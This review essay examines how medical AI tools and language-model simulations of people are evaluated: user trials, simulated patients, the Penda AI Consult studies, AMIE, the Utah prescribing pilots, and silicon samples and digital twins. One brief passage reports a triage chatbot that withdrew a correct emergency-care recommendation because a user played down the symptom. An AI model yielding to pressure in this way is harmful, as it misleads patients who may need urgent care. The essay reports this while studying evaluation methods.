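Trials with people are slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted their results. They added these checks after registering the trial plan. In the first, they compared each model's scores on 236 MedQA exam questions about the same conditions with the results of the people who had used it. The model scored higher in 56 of 60 comparisons, and in several it scored above 80% when fewer than 20% of users had answered correctly.

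The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so they did not predict which scenarios would give users trouble. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the size of the gap, because noise in the exam scores can hide a real correlation. With only six questions on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage, one answer could change a score by 10 percentage points or more.

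The second check replaced the participants with simulated users, which are language models prompted to play the person using the system under test. The study used GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language and not invent symptoms. It had ten conversations for each combination of model and scenario, 300 in total.

The simulated users did much better than the real ones. They named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated users chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Where simulated users scored 10 points higher on the chosen action, real users scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated and real users' scores.

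One likely reason is that GPT-4o reported the details of the scenario more completely than people did. Running the same prompt ten times is also more like questioning one patient ten times than questioning ten patients. The comparison covers only one simulator with one prompt, so a better simulator might come closer.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, tested whether newer models could predict how well people would understand discharge summaries. Hospitals give patients these summaries of their diagnosis, medicines and follow-up care when they leave. The researchers recruited 99 people online. Each person read three of four summaries and answered ten questions about each one, eight of them factual and two about how clear or difficult the summary seemed. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6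 answered the same questions while playing people of various ages, sexes, ethnicities and levels of education.

The models matched people's answers better on the factual questions than on the other two. On the factual questions, all four matched people with a college degree more closely than people without one. They also chose "I don't know" and "Not provided" less often than people did, and the largest mismatch was on a summary that was short but full of medical terms. Prompting the models to reason first improved some of the factual answers but did not reproduce the full range of people's less common answers.

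A hospital that tested its summaries only on simulated patients could therefore miss confusion among the people who most need clearer summaries. The human sample was also limited, because the participants were imagining that they were patients and only one was 65 or older, although older adults are the most likely to receive these summaries.

Some newer simulators imitate more difficult patients. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) keeps the medical facts of a case fixed and varies the patient's trust, patience and willingness to volunteer information. In *SIM-UT* (2026), simulated users play down their symptoms to a triage chatbot. In one exchange, the chatbot correctly recommended emergency care, then withdrew the warning when the user played down the symptom without adding any medical information.

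It is hard to establish whether simulated patients are realistic. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared a deliberately vague simulator with an earlier one. They preferred the vague one in 46.3% of 41 dialogues and the earlier one in 24.4%, but they agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict (0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.48 when the researchers counted only cases where the physicians made definite judgements. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes checking realism more directly, by comparing simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones from chatbot logs, including some about health.

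I trust simulated users more for finding failures than for estimating success rates. Anyone who reads the *SIM-UT* exchange can see the chatbot's mistake, whether a person or a program typed the messages. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) reports 99.10% accuracy at following medical flowcharts in simulated conversations, but this is weak evidence of how well real patients would do with the system. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) recommends testing with simulated patients before running expensive studies with people, which seems sensible as long as the studies with people do follow.

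### Imagined symptoms and old models

The participants in the Oxford trial were playing a role, without pain or fear to motivate them. They could answer a chatbot's questions only from a written scenario, whereas a real patient can check whether it hurts to bend their neck. Real patients might therefore give better information, or stress might make them give worse information. Bean and colleagues used scenarios to limit the risk to participants, and recommend more realistic tests once models succeed on these. They also note that the conditions were common, so a chatbot might be more useful for rare illnesses that people can't recognise themselves.

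A second objection is that all three models were more than two years old by the end of 2026. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the trial's researchers replies that studies of triage with newer systems suggest the same problems remain.

This reply is only partly convincing. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a newer product, which under-triaged more than half of the emergencies, but it did so without human users. Such a test can show that a model still gives bad advice, but not whether people still leave out symptoms or ignore good suggestions. Newer models may also get some of the missing details by asking questions, as they sometimes did in the tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues.

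The percentages from the Oxford trial are therefore a poor guide to current chatbots. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them would do better, and only another trial with users can test this.

### A symptom checker that helped

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, found that Ada, a symptom-checking app, improved people's decisions, but ChatGPT did not. In March 2024, 600 people in Germany each read one of 27 cases written by real patients who were deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, saw advice from either Ada or ChatGPT, and then chose again.

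The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's advice but barely changed with ChatGPT's, going from 54.8% to 54.2%. Ada's advice was correct in 19 of the 27 cases, or 70%, so people who saw it came fairly close to the accuracy they would have had by always following it.

The participants saw a prepared results screen rather than using either tool themselves. ChatGPT had received the full description of each case, so missing symptoms can't explain why it didn't help. Either its advice was no better than the participants' own judgement, or they did not make good use of it. In separate interviews with 24 people who did use the tools, some criticised generic responses or felt overwhelmed by the amount of information. Ada might help less in ordinary use, because the researchers entered the symptoms and patients might enter them less accurately.

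A language model may also be unable to improve these decisions much. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of earlier studies, reports average triage accuracy of about 47–62% for lay people and 58–70% for language models. If a model is only slightly more accurate than its users, even those who follow its advice exactly will make only slightly better decisions.

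### Chatbots that ask questions first

If users leave out important symptoms, the chatbot could interview them, as a doctor would. Google has tested this with its Gemini models in three randomised studies of people with their own health concerns.

The largest experiment is *SymptomAI*, by Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026). Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. The basic version let the user guide the conversation. Two versions asked standard questions from medical training, such as when the symptom began and how severe it was, and two chose their own questions. The researchers later compared the chatbots' lists of possible diagnoses with what participants said a clinician had told them.

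All four interviewing versions were significantly more accurate than the basic one, by an average of 27.57%. The versions with standard questions included the right diagnosis in their top five in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for the versions that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbots' lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, although the clinicians could not ask their own questions.

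These results suggest that asking questions can reduce the first loss in the Oxford trial. They do not address the second, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's diagnoses and did not test whether users made better decisions. Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a clinician's diagnosis. Some had received it before the conversation, which could have influenced how they described their symptoms.

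Users seem to like chatbots that ask them for context. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss a health question of their own with two chatbots in random order. One was an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other, called Wayfinding AI, had further training to ask for context. People rated Wayfinding AI as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation. In earlier interviews, participants had valued such questions even when the answer came several turns later as a result. But the ratings don't measure the accuracy of the answers, and the chatbots' different screen layouts may also have affected them.

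*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The chatbot asks about the patient's situation, explains what to expect, suggests questions for the doctor and writes a summary. The comparison group used a chatbot based on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with only minimal instructions. The analysis covered 802 US adults who used one or the other between November 2025 and May 2026.

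After the conversation, 73.8% of people who had used the structured chatbot felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% in the other group. More of them were also confident that they knew what to ask (81.4% vs. 67.1%). Clinicians who did not know the study's design rated 67.2% of the structured conversations as comprehensive at every step, compared with 50.6% of the others. They rated both kinds of conversation similarly high for safety.

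This is the clearest benefit users reported in any of these trials, but its size is uncertain. Only 79 survey responses came from the comparison group, which gives the 16.8-point difference in preparedness a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The survey covered 460 of 866 conversations, and people who found the chatbot useful may have been more likely to respond. Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with the clinicians' ratings, so feeling prepared is not a reliable sign of thorough preparation.

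None of the three Google studies had a group without AI, so they can't show that people do better with a chatbot than with a search engine. They are good evidence that one way of prompting or training a chatbot works better than another.

Huazhong University of Science and Technology ran a larger experiment in China between April and July 2025 to make that comparison. According to the registry entry for *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 adults each read one of 48 cases, listed up to three possible causes and chose how soon to seek care. They then used either DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. The researchers also gave the cases to 33 physicians and to four models without users. The entry gives no results.

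The rules for excluding participants could affect those results. The researchers left out people who answered "don't know" and anyone who finished in under six minutes with DeepSeek or under three minutes with the search engine. In ordinary use, some people skim a chatbot's reply or still don't know what is wrong after reading it, so excluding them could make either tool look more helpful than it is. The longer minimum time for DeepSeek could also leave that group with more careful participants, which would undo part of the benefit of random assignment.

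## Studies in working clinics

Only studies of real patients can show whether a language model improves anyone's health, because studies of imaginary illnesses can only test whether people choose the right action. In *Primary care in Kenya*, Korom and Kiptinness say that clinical software must help a clinician get a better outcome for the patient than the clinician would get alone. Both work for Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, which has since tested a language-model tool called AI Consult in two large studies. The results of the two studies seem at first to conflict.

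### Ways to test a system in use

The cheapest method is monitoring, in which the developer or the clinic records the system's outputs, what users do with them and what goes wrong. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, for example, evaluates advice that an early version of AI Consult had already given in routine use. Software records can also show how often clinicians use a tool, but not why they ignore it. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines eight months of such records with information from 42 staff members. Monitoring can reveal frequent or obvious faults, or a sudden change after an update, but not how patients would have done without the system.

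To measure a model's effect, testers need to split users at random between two versions, or between a version and nothing. Websites do this constantly, usually counting something easy, such as clicks. In medicine, outcomes that are easy to count can mislead. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) found that 7.9% of Penda's patients sought care elsewhere after receiving an inappropriate medicine, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. A developer who counted it as a success when patients didn't seek care elsewhere might reward inappropriate prescriptions.

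A clinical trial uses the same random assignment, but the researchers choose an outcome that matters to patients and calculate beforehand how many patients they need. Trials are slow, so the model being tested may be out of date before the results appear.

### The first AI Consult study

Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship but are not physicians. AI Consult checks their work. When a clinician finishes a section of a patient's record, GPT-4o reads it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but can ignore. In one case, a red warning led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button, which they did in about 60% of visits.

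From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not, over 39,849 visits. (The paper's visit counts for the two groups add up to 39,579, so the total may contain a misprint.) A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing who had used the tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

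The results below are for the main period, which began on 1 March. The error rates in the last two columns are calculated from the published reductions.

| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors (95% confidence interval) | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22–41%) | about 28% | about 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1–19%) | about 35% | about 31% |
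| Diagnosis | 16% (7–24%) | about 35% | about 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7–18%) | about 57% | about 49% |

The physicians still found an error in about half of the treatment plans made with the tool. But they often disagreed about what counted as an error. Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits, and their agreement was only 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement tends to hide a difference between groups rather than create one, so the finding that errors fell is more reliable than the error rates themselves.

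A more serious problem is that the physicians rated written records, which are also what the tool checks. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult typically wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. If a warning prompts a clinician to write down advice that the patient had already received, the record improves without any change in care. The results partly fit this explanation, since the largest improvement was in recording the patient's history. GPT-4.1's ratings of the records showed a 21.5% fall in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that notes written to pass one language model's checks may get especially high ratings from another.

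Most of the study's authors came from Penda, which developed the tool, or OpenAI, which makes the model inside it. OpenAI also paid for the study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians. Random assignment and blinded ratings reduce the risk of bias, but a study by people with less at stake would be more convincing.

Korom and colleagues found no clear benefit to patients. In telephone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the calls.

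### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the same tool that measured an outcome closer to patients' health. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, which was published in *Nature Medicine* and involved researchers from several institutions, including the University of Birmingham and a Kenyan research programme. It was more independent than the first study, but not completely. Korom and Kiptinness, who co-wrote the paper, hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool. OpenAI had no role in the trial.

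The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They assigned clinicians instead of patients because a clinician could apply what they learned from the tool in one visit to a later visit without it. Between April and July 2025, 9,691 patients enrolled, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which Agweyu and colleagues define to include returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or a death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians then reviewed each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

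Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI Consult group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The raw odds ratio is about 1.08, slightly against the tool. Adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians changed the odds ratio to 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool.

### Why the adjustment changed the direction

The mix of clinics differed between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group but 8.6% of the controls, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% of the AI Consult group and 13% of the controls. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, for instance because their patients are sicker, this imbalance can make a helpful tool look harmful.

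An invented example with two clinics shows how:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 failures in 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 in 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 in 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 in 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 in 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool lowers the failure rate at each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with the tool because most patients who got it were at the clinic with sicker patients. An adjusted analysis mainly compares patients within the same clinic, which removes this distortion. Differences between individual clinicians can distort the totals in the same way, and the researchers' model accounts for those too.

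Random assignment usually balances such differences, but it works less well with 103 clinicians than it would with 9,347 patients, so the adjusted figure is the better estimate. Neither figure shows an effect. The raw odds ratio has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.81 to 1.43, ignoring the grouping of patients by clinician, and both this interval and the adjusted one include 1, which would mean no difference. In absolute terms, the adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

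The paper's summary describes the tool as safe and reports that it "did not reduce treatment failure". Both claims are stronger than the data support. The trial's results make a large benefit or a large increase in treatment failure unlikely, but they do not show whether the tool prevents a few failures. The researchers caution that they could not measure rare harms precisely.

### Better records and similar prescriptions

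The trial confirmed that the records improved. Expert physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and clinicians with AI Consult had higher odds than the control group of recording an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), a comprehensive note (1.68) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). If half of the control group's treatment plans were appropriate, an odds ratio of 1.71 would mean that about 63% of the AI Consult group's plans were.

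More specific checks of care found little difference between the groups. Antibiotic treatment was correct for 42% of patients with a fever in the AI Consult group and 46% in the control group. The trial also found no clear differences in the diagnosis of high blood pressure in adults or malnutrition in children. Some of these comparisons were small, with only 315 patients in the antibiotic one, so the trial could have missed moderate improvements.

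The tool may have saved money. Spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, while running the model cost about $0.04. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the main results, and it leaves out the costs of building the software and training staff.

### Warnings that clinicians did not follow

To check the tool's advice directly, the expert physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered the clinician's decision to follow the advice or not justified in only 284 cases.

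The trial therefore measured the effect of offering advice, which is what a clinic needs to know before buying the tool. The trial doesn't show what would happen if clinicians followed all the good advice.

Penda had noticed the same problem in the first study by running AI Consult in "shadow mode" for clinicians without access, recording its signals without displaying them. Penda could then compare how often visits in each group ended with an unresolved red warning. At first, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, which suggested that the displayed warnings were having little effect.

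Penda responded by coaching clinicians, telling each of them how their rate compared with their colleagues', and making the tool faster and more reliable. The share of visits ending in red fell to 20% in the AI Consult group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. In the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors had fallen by only 4.3%, a change that could be due to chance. Coaching probably helped, but Penda also fixed the tool's technical problems at around the same time. In the later trial, the researchers added no incentives to use the tool.

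Reviewing red warnings can reveal bad advice, but not problems for which the tool gave no warning. In the first study, physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment signal was red and in 34% of those where it was green. Errors were therefore less common with a green signal, but that signal was far from proof that the treatment was right.

Staff reports can reveal individual failures that do not show up in averages. Penda received 12 patient safety reports during the first study, seven of them from the AI Consult group. In three of those seven, the tool had given a warning that could have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen it and acted on it. One of these three concerned a baby who died after the tool had repeatedly recommended checking the baby's breathing and giving oxygen. The software did not yet reliably display red warnings. In another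 three of the seven, the tool failed to suggest a safer choice. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice created a new risk, but staff may not have reported every incident.

### How the two results fit together

The first study counted errors in records, which were common, whereas the trial counted treatment failures, which affected about one patient in 50. Many primary care patients have illnesses that get better by themselves, so a wrong diagnosis often makes no difference within two weeks. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even meaningful improvements in clinical reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly.

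If treatment failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the first study, the failure rate would go from 2.0% to 1.74%, or about 2.6 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The trial could not have detected a change that small. The researchers had planned for about 9,000 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting the failure rate falling by half. The other two figures below are scaled from that plan.

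| Fall in the failure rate | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 9,000 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | about 42,000 |
| 2.0% to 1.74% | about 166,000 |

Hospitalisations and deaths are even rarer, affecting 14 patients in the AI Consult group and 17 in the control group. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

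The two studies are therefore compatible. Together they are good evidence that AI Consult improves records and probably some decisions, but neither shows that patients recover better. The trial may also have underestimated the tool's effect, because it began four days after the first study ended, in the same network, and some clinicians in its control group may have already learned from AI Consult. During the first study, the share of visits in which the tool's first signals included a red one fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool, which suggests they were learning to avoid mistakes before it warned them.

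Both studies used GPT-4o. A newer model might give better warnings, but a clinic would still have to get clinicians to act on them, and small benefits would still be hard to measure.

### A chatbot with a physician watching

A smaller study can check whether a system is safe enough to justify a large trial. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's medical chatbot, AMIE, with 100 patients at a clinic in Boston. Each patient discussed a health problem with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about symptoms, suggested possible diagnoses and wrote a summary for the clinician.

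A physician watched every conversation live through screen sharing and had to stop it if there was a risk of harm, if the patient became very distressed because of the AI, or if the patient asked to stop. The researchers also paused after the first ten patients to review all the data. No conversation met the criteria for stopping, though supervisors made remarks to three patients. One remark corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation had yet to happen.

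None of the 100 conversations was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic's staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether AMIE can recognise an emergency. Failure to do so was the main weakness in the tests of ChatGPT Health.

AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of 98 patients (90%), and its first suggestion was right for 56%. Three physicians determined the final diagnoses from patients' records eight weeks later without seeing AMIE's suggestions. But the clinicians who wrote those records had received AMIE's summary, so the chatbot could have influenced the diagnoses it was scored against. This is less of a concern for the 46 patients whose diagnosis was based on a test, and AMIE's accuracy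 remained high for them.

The study also found AMIE's plans similar in overall quality to the clinicians' own, although the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. When clinicians had read the summary, they called it helpful in 75% of their survey responses. But the study had no comparison group of patients who went to their appointments without using AMIE, so it can't show that AMIE improved these appointments.

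The design was better at revealing practical problems. Slow responses forced the researchers to switch to a faster model halfway through, and clinicians had no chance to read the summary before 16 of the 60 visits for which they completed a survey. A hospital would want to fix these problems before paying for a trial with thousands of patients.

### Utah's staged approval

Regulators can also test a system by reducing human oversight in steps. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatment. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

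- For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve each prescription before the patient receives it.
- Up to the 500th patient, the system prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system refers to a person.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also requires it to monitor and minimise risks throughout the 12-month pilot. The agreement is not a state endorsement of the technology.

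The first stage can catch frequent mistakes before they reach patients. But 100 patients give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If physicians agreed with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be from about 89% to 98%. Physicians might also approve a questionable prescription that they would not have written themselves. If no serious adverse events occurred in 500 patients, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%.

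The last stage is weaker at finding rare mistakes. A bad prescription that causes no reported problem has a one in ten chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample includes at least one reaches 90% only when there are about 22 such prescriptions. This limitation is acceptable for acne treatment because its risks are low. Like the AMIE study, the pilot has no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients' skin improves more than it would under a doctor's care.

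An earlier Utah pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, drew stronger objections. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a plan for clinicians to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system can approve any on its own. The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that the state had not consulted it, and warned that patients who keep renewing medicines without an assessment could stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still approving every renewal in the first phase.

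That reply addresses unsafe renewals in the first phase, but not the slower harm that the Board described. Each renewal can look reasonable by itself while the patient misses a change of treatment that a doctor would have made at an appointment. Detecting this would require comparing the health of people who use the system with that of similar people who see a doctor for renewals, over a year or more.

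## Comparing models with human survey and experiment data

A model that stands in for members of the public should sometimes make mistakes, unlike one that advises clinicians. If 30% of voters can't name their senator, a good simulation of 1,000 voters should include about 300 who can't. Researchers and companies now use language models this way to test questionnaires, products and policy messages before paying people to respond, or instead of paying them. The distribution of the model's answers should match that of people's answers, including their disagreements and errors. Social scientists have published the results of thousands of surveys and experiments that testers can use for comparison.

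### Matching an average, a spread, a relation and an effect

A model's answers can match people's in one respect and differ in another. Suppose 50 renters and 50 homeowners rate a proposal for rent control from 0 to 100. Forty of the renters and ten of the owners give it 90, and everyone else gives it 10. A model prompted to answer as each of the same 100 people gives 55 for every renter and 45 for every owner. A researcher then shows everyone an argument for the proposal and asks again.

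| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 50 | 50 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 40 | 5 |
| Gap between renters and owners | 48 | 10 |
| Correlation between renting and rating | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Effect of the argument on the average | +4 | +12 |

The averages are identical, but a researcher who looked only at them would not learn that the proposal divides people. The narrow spread of the model's answers would also make the results look too precise. The usual margin of error for the average is about ±8 points with the people's answers and ±1 with the model's.

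The model's answers understate the gap in opinion between renters and owners but overstate how reliably housing predicts opinion. Housing predicts the model's answers perfectly, whereas one in five real people disagrees with most of their group. The model's answers also make the argument seem three times as persuasive as it is. Which of these errors matters depends on how the model is used. A campaign choosing between two arguments could tolerate the wrong spread of answers if the model ranked the arguments correctly.

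### Silicon samples and the first critique

Argyle and colleagues made the idea well known in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real survey participants, had it answer as each of them, and compared the results with the participants' own answers. They called the output a silicon sample and reported encouraging results. Their standard, algorithmic fidelity, is stricter than matching averages. Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) describes it as how well the relationships among ideas, attitudes and contexts in a model reflect those in human populations.

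In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, published the same year, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues turned American opinion polls into a test called OpinionQA. They compared models' answers with those of many demographic groups and found large mismatches, which persisted when they told a model to answer as a member of a particular group.

In an early critique, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT play different people and rate their feelings towards 11 social and political groups, then compared the ratings with a large American election survey. The averages were close, but comparing only averages would have missed that ChatGPT's answers varied less than people's and that the relations between variables often differed from those in the survey. Small changes to the prompt also changed the results.

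### SimBench

Early studies used different tasks and scoring methods, which made them hard to compare. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, including opinion polls, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles, with participants from more than 130 countries. The model is given a description of a group and a multiple-choice question, and predicts what share of the group chose each option. The researchers then compare these predictions with the real shares.

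They measure the gap with the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. If P is the distribution of people's answers, Q is the model's prediction and U gives every option an equal share, the score is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)).

Suppose people split 70%, 20% and 10% over three options, and the model predicts 90%, 5% and 5%. The distance between people and model is half of 20 + 15 + 5, or 20 points. The distance between people and equal shares is 36.7 points, so the score is 100 × (1 − 20/36.7), or about 45. A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting equal shares scores 0. In practice, the researchers divide by the average distance between people and equal shares across the whole dataset, because the formula above would divide by zero when people split evenly.

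Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Models generally predicted stated opinions better than choices in gambles and moral dilemmas. Letting them reason for longer before answering did not meaningfully help.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with versions trained to be helpful assistants and found that this instruction training had mixed effects. It raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but lowered them on the questions that divided people most. A base model learns to reproduce the range of things people write, while later training rewards it for settling on one good answer. The gains outweighed the losses overall, at least for larger models, but pollsters are often most interested in the questions that divide people.

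All 45 models are old by the standards of late 2026. Among eight of them, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, so current models would probably score higher. The size of the gain is uncertain because training that rewards a single good answer could still lower their scores.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model that imitates one person, usually with a long record of that person's answers in its prompt. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides such records for over 2,000 people, each of whom answered more than 500 questions. In the first tests, twins built from these records had an average accuracy of 72% on questions the researchers had held back. That was 88% of the consistency people showed when they answered the same questions twice.

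Those tests did not show how well a model would do with less information. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies had 164 outcomes on topics such as hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions, acting as each person's digital twin.

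Accuracy here is 1 minus the average difference between the person's and the twin's answers, with that difference expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The correlation instead measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers.

| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
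|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers, including those facts | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Random answers score 0.63, so an accuracy of 0.75 is much less impressive than it looks. The hundreds of extra answers did not make the model significantly more accurate than 14 demographic facts did, but they made it somewhat better at ranking people. These results are compatible because if every twin's answer is one point too high, the twins rank people perfectly but get every answer wrong.

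The twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes, much as simulated patients in the Oxford trial varied less than real users. The twins' average answer was off by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from asking only about ten people. On questions with correct answers, the twins tended to answer perfectly even when the people they imitated did not.

A single answer on a rating scale is noisy, so even an ideal twin would not reach a correlation of 1. But that noise affects every row of the table, so it can't explain why a long record of someone's answers added so little. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.23, so the choice among models available at the time doesn't explain the poor results either. In September 2026, Smith and colleagues of the Pew Research Center again concluded that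 surveys of digital twins estimate public opinion poorly, in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*

### Predicting the results of experiments

Predicting an experiment's result is easier in one way, because the researcher needs only the difference between two groups. If a model rates every policy ten points too high, whether or not it has read an argument for the policy, the error cancels out and the estimated effect of the argument is still right.

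The strongest evidence for simulation comes from experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They gave GPT-4 the same materials as the participants and had it simulate the responses of a variety of Americans. They then predicted each experiment's effects from the differences in GPT-4's average responses between conditions, and these predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85.

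The later version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. Its predictions still correlated highly with the real effects in studies that were not public when its training data ended, so it can't simply have memorised the results. However, it systematically overestimated the size of effects. A correlation does not reveal this, because it would still be 1 if every predicted effect were exactly twice the real one.

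Correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies, which are experiments that test many treatments side by side. Megastudies are closer to the choice a campaign or health service faces when picking the best of several similar messages. The model's predictions were still about as accurate as experts' combined forecasts.

Results are more mixed outside survey experiments. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy on 276 economics field experiments, with lower accuracy on those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. How good 78% is depends on how accurate it would be to always predict the most common result.

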